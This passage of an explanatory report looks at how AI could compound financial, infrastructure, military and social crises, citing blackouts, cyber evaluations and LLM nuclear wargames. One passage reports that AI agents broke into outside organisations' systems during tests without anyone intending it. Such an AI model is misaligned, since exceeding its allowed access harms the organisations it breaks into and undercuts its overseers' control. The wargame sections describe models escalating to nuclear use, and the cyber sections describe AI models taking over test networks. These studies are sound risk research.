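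The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, has focused more on AI inside financial firms. In November 2024 it said the main weaknesses were reliance on a few suppliers, similar behaviour across markets, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these weaknesses. Official attention has since shifted towards debt, which fits the evidence.

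### When war and weather reach the same lenders

In October 2026, the IMF's three main dangers to financial stability were a fall in AI markets, a jump in government borrowing costs and a major cyberattack. It judged that none of them would necessarily threaten the financial system alone, but that each could if financial weaknesses amplified it (Bentzien, 2026, *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*). This fits the familiar model of a trigger acting on a stress, with leverage as the stress. It does not imply that the three dangers compound one another.

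The war in the Middle East provides a better reason to expect compounding. AI investment has offset some of the damage from expensive energy, and the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% and inflation of 4.7% for 2026, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). If AI investment collapsed, that support would disappear. The harms would compound, rather than just add up, if inflation kept central banks from cutting interest rates in response. In 2001 the Federal Reserve softened the dot-com crash by cutting its rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. But in early December 2026 traders expected it to raise rates because of inflation, and the American government was paying over 5% to borrow for ten years, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports. An AI crash during an energy shock could therefore do more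 damage than the same crash in calmer times.

Government bonds may also give investors less protection than they used to. Their prices often rise when shares fall, because frightened investors buy them. But the IMF found in April that shares and long-term bonds in the largest advanced economies fell together after the war began.

An end to the boom would also have a dampening effect, because it would reduce data centres' demand for borrowed money, electricity and building materials. Inflation and borrowing costs might then fall, and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates after all. How much the two crises compound depends on which effect is faster, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Conversely, the IMF warns that energy shortages could hold back AI investment.

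Climate change affects some of the same balance sheets, but more slowly. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, estimated that natural disasters caused about $107 billion of insured losses worldwide in 2025, the sixth year in a row above $100 billion. Insurers respond by raising prices or withdrawing coverage. In 2024 State Farm announced that it would not renew about 72,000 home and apartment policies in California. Buyers usually need insurance to get a mortgage, so a house that nobody will insure is harder to sell and gives the bank that holds its mortgage weaker security. If an AI crash then reduced borrowers' incomes, more of them would default, and banks would recover less by selling their houses.

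This link looks weak at present. A year of insured disaster losses is less than 3% of what Nasdaq companies lost in one week of November. Kristian Blickle, Sarah Hamerling and Donald Morgan of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied 25 years of American weather disasters and found small or insignificant effects on banks. Life insurers have also bought much of the private credit, while property insurers, which are mostly different companies, pay for fires and floods. The danger would grow if insurers left whole regions at once, because house prices could then fall before a disaster happened and over a much wider area than any fire could burn.

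### What AI could do for stability and growth

AI already helps some institutions manage risk. The American Treasury credited machine learning with preventing or recovering $1 billion of cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues found that a Chinese lender's machine-learning model predicted defaults better than traditional methods did, particularly after a sudden change in regulation disrupted lending. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements built models that forecast strain in currency, money and government bond markets three to twelve months ahead, with errors up to 27% smaller than those of a standard statistical method.

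Such forecasts could give regulators time to act. Unlike a weather forecast, though, a published financial forecast can change what it predicts. If banks and funds all trusted the same warning of trouble in March, they would sell assets in February, which could start the trouble early. A regulator could still keep its forecast private and use it to check whether banks had enough cash.

Faster growth would help more. If a government owes a full year's national output, each extra percentage point of annual growth reduces its debt by about 1% of output a year. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). But economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. Daron Acemoglu estimated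 in 2024 that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over a decade, which would hardly affect public debt. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel compared AI with electricity and earlier computers, and suggested it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth every year.

Both estimates came before the most recent advances, and Acemoglu's now looks low given what the technology can do, though firms may still be slow to use it well. The optimists could be right about growth and investors in AI could still lose a great deal of money. Railways made Britain richer over several decades, but many people who bought railway shares in the 1840s lost their savings. An AI developer could go bankrupt if it has to repay its lenders in 2028 but doesn't get enough customers until 2032.

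## Could AI bring down several kinds of infrastructure at once?

A power cut affects everyone in the area within seconds, while a fall in share prices takes weeks or months to affect people who own no shares. Electricity runs phone masts, card machines, water pumps, hospital equipment and petrol stations, and engineers need phones, fuel and clear roads to restore power. Many of these services also depend on a few cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, and increasingly on a few AI developers.

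AI could therefore disrupt several kinds of infrastructure in two ways. Attackers could use it to break into control systems, or a product that many operators share could fail everywhere on the same day. Neither has yet caused a large blackout, so the best guide to the consequences is a blackout unrelated to AI.

### The Iberian blackout, hour by hour

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, traces the failure to excessive voltage in Spain. The grid had enough power. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and triggered more. About 2,000 megawatts of generation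 disconnected in 20 seconds, and the lines to France and Morocco disconnected four seconds later. Automatic systems cut off customers, which helps when a grid is short of power but does not lower the voltage.

*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) lists trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments among the things that stopped immediately. Phone masts switched to batteries and failed in stages as these ran down. *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) found that after two hours about 12% of users on the worst-affected network had no signal. Between 21:00 and 22:00 the figure was over half in many regions. Morocco kept its power, but popular websites there took over 20% longer to load because some operators' international connections ran through Spain.

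During the afternoon the failures worsened one another. Emergency generators began to run out of fuel because petrol stations couldn't pump it and tankers were stuck in traffic after the lights went out. *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) reports that tankers in Portugal needed police escorts by 14:45 Spanish time, and that major hospitals there were dangerously low on fuel by 17:30. A small data centre in Madrid ran its generator on fuel from employees' cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned.

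Portuguese hospitals lost access to electronic records within minutes, and many went back to paper. Some stopped using their scanners to save power, so stroke patients had to go to Coimbra. Health workers in the north moved vaccines to a supermarket's refrigerators. Electric pumps failed in several hospitals, which made dialysis impossible there. Beck Peccoz reports that the water supply held, which may also be true, since a building's pumps can fail while the mains still work.

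Engineers restarted the grid in pieces. Some power stations can start without outside electricity and supply a small area, which engineers then connect to its neighbours. Eight of these "islands" were running in Spain by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, and France and Morocco also helped. The high-voltage network was working again by 00:22 the next day in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain. At 06:00, more than half of mobile users in parts of Andalusia still had no signal.

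Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected (95% interval 28 to 300) in the three days starting with the blackout, a rise of 2.4%. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

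The mild weather probably kept the toll down. After a typhoon cut off power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days. This fits the idea that blackouts and extreme weather compound each other, but the typhoon would have caused some deaths even without a blackout.

### When a shared supplier fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled over 5,000 flights that day, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days.

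Parametrix, which analyses cloud risk for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. That is about 7% of what the American economy produces in a day. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that 97% of the affected software was running again.

Cloud companies had several failures in late 2025. On 20 October a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, shops and messaging services in many countries for about 15 hours. On 29 October Microsoft's cloud failed for about eight hours. On 18 November Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the world's websites, had serious problems for about three hours, and ChatGPT was among the services that stopped working. Cloudflare's software had crashed because a file it read, which feeds the company's machine-learning system for detecting bots, had doubled in size.

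These failures reached many industries at once, but they didn't black out cities or stop the water supply. Grid operators mostly run their control systems on their own equipment rather than in a public cloud. They would be more exposed if they relied on AI from the same few suppliers. The US Department of Energy has launched a platform where power companies can attack AI models to find their weaknesses, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

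An AI model that gives wrong answers could be harder to deal with than one that crashes. The failure of CrowdStrike's update was obvious. But in a hypothetical case where grid operators all relied on the same model to forecast demand, they might not notice that its predictions were too low until a cold snap left them all short of power.

### What the tests of AI attackers measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks. One test, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also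 completed Cooling Tower, a test focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

AISI then spent five months preparing a harder test, Zero Energy, with many of the protections a careful company would use. It simulates a research company, not a power supplier. In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run.

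The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human helper might improve them. The test is strong evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar security problems, but much weaker evidence that they could evade a competent security team.

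A power grid would present further obstacles. Its control equipment is often separate from the office network and differs from one company to the next. Intruders who reached it would need to know which switches to open, and then stop the operators from closing them. To black out several countries, they would have to do this at many companies at about the same time. None of AISI's published tests measures whether AI could do this.

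Other evidence is mixed. The security company Frenos found that the best commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Frenos had supplied the information the models needed, and they sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) judged current systems "far from reliable end-to-end attackers", partly because they struggled with long attacks. That judgement looks dated after AISI's December result.

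These abilities are also spreading. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without help is no longer limited to a few closed models. A developer can cut off a criminal who uses its closed model, but it can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

### Attacks on real utilities

Hackers have caused blackouts, but only short ones. In December 2015 they cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. A year later another attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. In December 2025 attackers damaged systems at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and entered the network of a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses, but electricity and heat kept flowing.

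Cyberattacks can also cause physical damage. Stuxnet, a malicious program from around 2010, reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). Chin classifies cyberattacks as a linear risk, in which one cause leads fairly directly to one harm. That fits Stuxnet, but the Iberian blackout suggests that an attack on a grid would do much of its harm indirectly, by disrupting phone service, fuel supplies and hospitals.

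The 2017 program NotPetya came closer to hitting many industries at once. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine, and it spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers in ten days, partly because a power cut in Ghana had, unusually, limited the damage by keeping one essential server offline while the program spread.

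Hackers have used Anthropic's Claude to attack a Mexican water utility, but they failed to reach its operational controls. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their own AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, which neither company had intended. No blackout followed any of these incidents, but the agents' break-ins suggest that AI could attack infrastructure without any person choosing to.

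### Can AI help defenders more?

The skills that help an attacker find a flaw in software also help the software's owner find it first. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to check a test version of its research platform. The models found several real faults, including one that let attackers impersonate other users.

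Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it. A website's owner can install a fix in minutes, but a water company may have to wait months until it can safely shut down a pump, and some control equipment is so old that its maker no longer supplies fixes. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it. AI may therefore help well-run software companies before it helps utilities, which could leave utilities more exposed for some years.

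Releasing security updates quickly also has risks. CrowdStrike's update was meant to protect computers from new attacks, and it did so much damage because it went to every customer at once. Sending an update to a small group first would catch many such mistakes, but it would leave everyone else unprotected for longer. As AI shortens the time attackers need, that delay becomes more dangerous.

AI might also help grid operators prevent blackouts. American national laboratories have developed a model that explores how a power grid could behave. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reports a developer's claim that the model has done computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. The voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30, two hours before the Iberian blackout, and better forecasts might have helped operators prepare. Faster computation would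 have been little use to a human operator in the last 24 seconds.

Ordinary automation might have helped more. Spain had equipment that could lower the voltage, but operators had to connect it manually, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32. But in Ukraine, engineers were able to restore power by hand after hackers had disabled their computers. A safe grid probably needs automatic controls for the first few seconds of a failure and people who can run it by hand afterwards.

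### Has any outage come close to collapse?

The Iberian blackout ended before many shops ran out of food or most hospitals ran out of fuel. In 2011 the German parliament's technology assessment office studied a hypothetical blackout lasting weeks across several German states. It concluded that essential supplies would fail within days and that a collapse of society could hardly be prevented.

Longer outages have killed many people, but the societies survived. During extreme cold in February 2021, more than 4.5 million Texan homes lost power, some for days. Power cuts stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. The state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last homes waited about 11 months for electricity. A study for the island's government estimated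 2,975 additional deaths in roughly the first five months. Many people left, but those who stayed still had a government, shops and hospitals.

Puerto Rico's experience suggests that the German assessment was too pessimistic about how people cope, but the island had only about 3.3 million residents, and the mainland United States could send fuel, food and repair crews. Germany would get less outside help per person, and a blackout across several continents would leave almost nobody able to send help. Ukrainians have coped under harder conditions. Russia has bombed their grid since 2022 and by mid-2024 had destroyed or captured more than half of the country's generating capacity, but Ukrainians kept the country running with repairs, rationing, generators and electricity from the European Union.

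Separate grids also limit how far a failure can spread. The rest of Europe's grid continued normally when Spain and Portugal disconnected, and Texas has its own grid, so its neighbours kept most of their power in 2021. But that separation also meant Texas could import very little electricity when it needed it.

AI would have to overcome these limits to turn an outage into a collapse. It could make attacks easy enough that attackers could hit many grids at once and strike again while crews were still restoring power. The greatest danger would be lasting physical damage. A large transformer can take over a year to replace, and manufacturers could not quickly make hundreds of them. No cyberattack has destroyed equipment on that scale. If one did during a war or a severe winter, repair crews, fuel and foreign help might all be scarce.

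## Does AI make war more likely or harder to contain?

A war could wreck transformers, ports and factories on a scale that no cyberattack has approached. AI might make such a war more likely, or make a small one harder to stop. Nobody has yet shown that AI has started a war. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says concrete scenarios in which AI errors trigger or prolong a war are still lacking. The evidence comes mainly from older technologies, recent wars in which AI played a supporting part, and simulations.

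### The race for a breakthrough

If a government believes that the first country to build far more powerful AI will dominate the others, it has a reason to skip safety tests and, if it is falling behind, to attack before its rival finishes. President Trump expressed this belief in November 2026, when he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that countries would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival win, and that this threat could discourage a reckless race.

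Governments sometimes attack a rival's dangerous technology. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An open attack on Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war and might gain little, because engineers could already have copied the software elsewhere, so secret sabotage seems more likely than bombing.

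Better information can calm an arms race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few. AI can help analysts study such photographs, but AI progress is harder to measure from space than missile numbers, because a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable the models inside it are.

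### Minutes to decide

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine might take half that. Once officers have detected and checked the launch, a president may have less than ten minutes to respond. If AI helps an enemy attack faster, commanders may feel they must act before they have checked the facts. Liao says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries.

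American and Chinese security experts also warned, in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. They could easily mistake an accident for an attack, since AI agents have already broken into outside systems without anyone intending it.

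Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If software cuts the time it takes to check a warning from six minutes to one, the president gains five minutes to think. Whether leaders use that time depends partly on their weapons. Leaders with submarines that can survive an attack can wait, but those who fear losing all their missiles may feel they have to fire.

### False alarms and hidden missiles

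In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An AI warning system might make similar mistakes, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on.

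AI could instead provide a valuable second opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in ten million, and a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Suppose a second system has the same error rate but fails for unrelated reasons. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so about nine in ten joint alarms would be real. If both systems relied on the same AI model, they might fail together, and the second opinion would be much less useful.

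AI may also help analysts find mobile missiles and submarines, which countries hide so that they can retaliate after an attack. A government that thought its rival could find them all might fire first in a crisis. There is no public evidence that any country can reliably track another's submarines, and navies can respond with quieter vessels and decoys. But a government might still panic if it wrongly believed that a rival could find its weapons.

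### Cheap autonomous weapons

Drones might make governments more willing to use force, because they can attack without risking their own soldiers. Drones also give small armed groups a kind of air power. In Ukraine, a basic attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and some can use AI to steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal. Drones have made it hard for either army to advance, which has probably helped to prolong the war, though they did not cause it. Frudd reports that the United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

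However, losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a strike that he said might have killed 150 people, because he thought it disproportionate. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that wargame participants escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, but were also more willing to send drones. Drones may therefore cause more incidents, each of which is less likely to lead to war.

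Cheap weapons can also help defenders. Ukraine had almost no navy left, but it used sea drones and missiles to push Russian warships away from its coast. This helped it resume grain exports in 2023, which reduced the war's harm to the world's food supply. Fully autonomous swarms might be more dangerous, because two of them could react to each other before a commander could intervene, but no such clash has happened yet.

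### Chips and minerals

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Each side can cut off something the other needs, and a country that loses an essential supply might fight for it. In 1941, Japan attacked Southeast Asia partly to get oil after the United States stopped selling it any.

The United States and China are still restricting trade with each other. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that Chinese shipments of rare earths remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. But these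 disputes have led to bargaining rather than fighting, and the two countries have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Chips are also less worth fighting over than oil, because an army that captured a chip factory would need foreign machines, materials and engineers to keep it running. Restrictions on chip sales may be the greater danger. If China can't buy Taiwan's best chips anyway, it has less to lose from a war that stops their production.

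### Language models in simulated crises

Governments are starting to use language models for military analysis, so researchers have tested what the models recommend in a crisis. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models, all now long out of date, play the leaders of fictional countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common.

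In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the escalation reached threats of strategic strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. When one side made nuclear threats or strikes, the other reduced its escalation only 25% of the time.

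GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents.

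The games probably encouraged aggression, because each one had a winner and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions.

A larger test gave a much lower rate of nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, along with others on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%.

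Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than decisions. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would include at least one strike. The rest is probably due to the setting. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, while Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating.

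The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes to how people use the models substantially reduced escalation in a wargame.

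We can't infer much from these experiments about how often real governments would escalate. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between America and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But nobody has measured whether leaders who receive aggressive advice from a model follow it. The experiments are stronger evidence that a model's advice in a crisis is unreliable, and that a model can give one reassuring answer and still be unsafe.

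### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some version of this promise, according to Jensen and colleagues.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Officials held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

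The planned US-China AI incident channel could help if an AI agent acted without orders. A government that learned its own AI had broken into a foreign network could tell the other side before it retaliated. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The other side would also have to answer, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

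Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

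A promise to keep humans involved may also mean little in practice if they have too little time to check the software's suggestions. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target in Gaza that software had suggested. The Israeli military disputed the account.

### What a war over Taiwan would do at once

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war there would harm several systems at once. Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, so new AI data centres would soon run short of them. Investors would probably sell AI shares, and large cloud companies would still owe rent on data centres they could not fill with chips. About a fifth of the world's seaborne trade by value also passes through the Taiwan Strait, though many ships could take a longer route.

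In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of a year's world output. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cost about 5%, more than the pandemic cost in 2020. In an earlier study, Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or military escalation. These totals depend heavily on how long the fighting lasts and how many countries impose sanctions.

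A war could cause many harms without those harms making each other worse. Some would overlap, because a company that has stopped building data centres no longer needs the missing chips. Others would make each other worse. Shipping delays, for example, would raise prices, which would make it harder for central banks to respond to a fall in AI shares, as in an energy shock. The published estimates give totals for the whole war, so they can't show whether the harms would overlap more than they would worsen each other.

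A 10% fall in output would be a severe depression, but many countries have survived worse. Nuclear escalation is the more likely route to collapse. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 15 wargames of a Taiwan invasion in which players could use nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was failing, and a few games ended in a large nuclear exchange. The players had no real country to lose, so we can use the games to identify a dangerous moment but not to estimate its probability.

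The demand for AI chips makes Taiwan more important to everyone, so a war over it would do more harm, and the winner would perhaps gain more. Cheap drones that use AI could help Taiwan sink an invasion fleet, but they could also help China enforce a blockade.

### Does a hotter climate cause wars?

Climate change could add to the risk of war, but researchers disagree about how much. In 2013, Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies and found that a shift of one standard deviation towards hotter or more extreme weather increased conflict between groups by about 14%. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues objected to how the three had selected and combined the studies, and concluded that the evidence was mixed.

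Katharine Mach and colleagues tried to settle the dispute in 2019 by questioning 11 experts from both sides. The experts thought climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They considered poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and recent violence more important. They estimated a 13% chance that climate would substantially raise the risk with 2°C of warming, and a 26% chance with 4°C.

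These figures concern civil wars. Wars between countries are harder to link to drought or heat. In April 2025, after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, India suspended a water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers fought for four days in May. The massacre triggered the conflict, not a water shortage, though a drier climate might make such a dispute harder to settle. No study has measured whether AI and climate change together make war more likely than their separate effects would suggest.

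### From nuclear war to famine

Nuclear war could affect the climate much more than climate change affects war. Burning cities would produce soot, which sunlight could warm and lift into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot could then block sunlight for years, cooling the land and ruining harvests in countries that took no part in the war.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled the resulting famine in 2022. They estimated how many people would have no food two years after the war if international trade stopped:

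| War | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| India–Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia, 4,400 larger weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

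In all four cases, hunger threatens more people than the explosions kill. A war with 250 small weapons could kill more than 10% of humanity, the lower threshold for a global catastrophe.

The main dispute is about the soot. Its amount is a product of several uncertain factors:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough.

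In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small nuclear weapons and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel and that the simulation stopped the fire too early. In 2020, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the result depended strongly on how much fuel there was. Large wildfires provide some observational evidence, although they burn forests rather than concrete cities. Smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres as the sun warmed it. In 2025, the US National Academies found large uncertainties at most steps from explosion to famine.

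Even if the soot estimates are much too high, the result might still be a disaster. Halving every factor in the formula would cut the soot from the American–Russian war to a sixteenth, or about 9 million tonnes. That is between the amounts for the two smallest wars in the table and, by the same method, would leave roughly half a billion people without food.

Another reason the famine estimates are probably too high is that people would try to adapt. They could eat grain that now feeds animals, plant hardier crops and share their reserves. Trade would save many lives in the smaller wars, when some regions would still have food to sell. But governments that banned exports during the much milder shortages of 2008 and 2022 might well do so again, and the war itself could destroy ports, fuel supplies and payment systems. Importing countries would then be unable to buy foreign food just when lost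 harvests made them need it most.

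## Does AI weaken societies' capacity to cope with other crises?

After a failed harvest or a long blackout, people need a government that can pay for help and deliver it, and they need to believe what it tells them. If AI weakened either the government's ability to help or people's trust in it, it would make other crises worse, including those AI did not cause.

Bales suggests four ways AI could weaken a society's capacity to cope with other crises: a broken social contract (the understanding that people accept a society's rules because they share in its benefits), exhausted institutions, elites too well protected to act, and disinformation. Lawrence and colleagues already count economic inequality and distrust of institutions as global stresses, so AI might do most of its damage by worsening existing problems.

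### How AI could lower workers' share of income

When software takes over a task, firms need fewer people to do it, which tends to lower wages. But cheaper production can let firms sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks. New technology also creates new kinds of work, as computers created IT support. Bales accepts that these gains may outweigh the losses, but notes that wages could still fall while workers learn new skills.

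Workers can also fall behind without losing their jobs. Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of companies, land and machines, so

total pay = labour's share × national income.

Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI lowers workers' share to 50% and income grows by 10%, total pay falls to 55. Income has to grow by 20% to keep total pay at 60. If it grows by 30%, workers and owners receive 65 each, a gain of 8% for workers and 63% for owners. Inequality would then rise even though average pay had increased.

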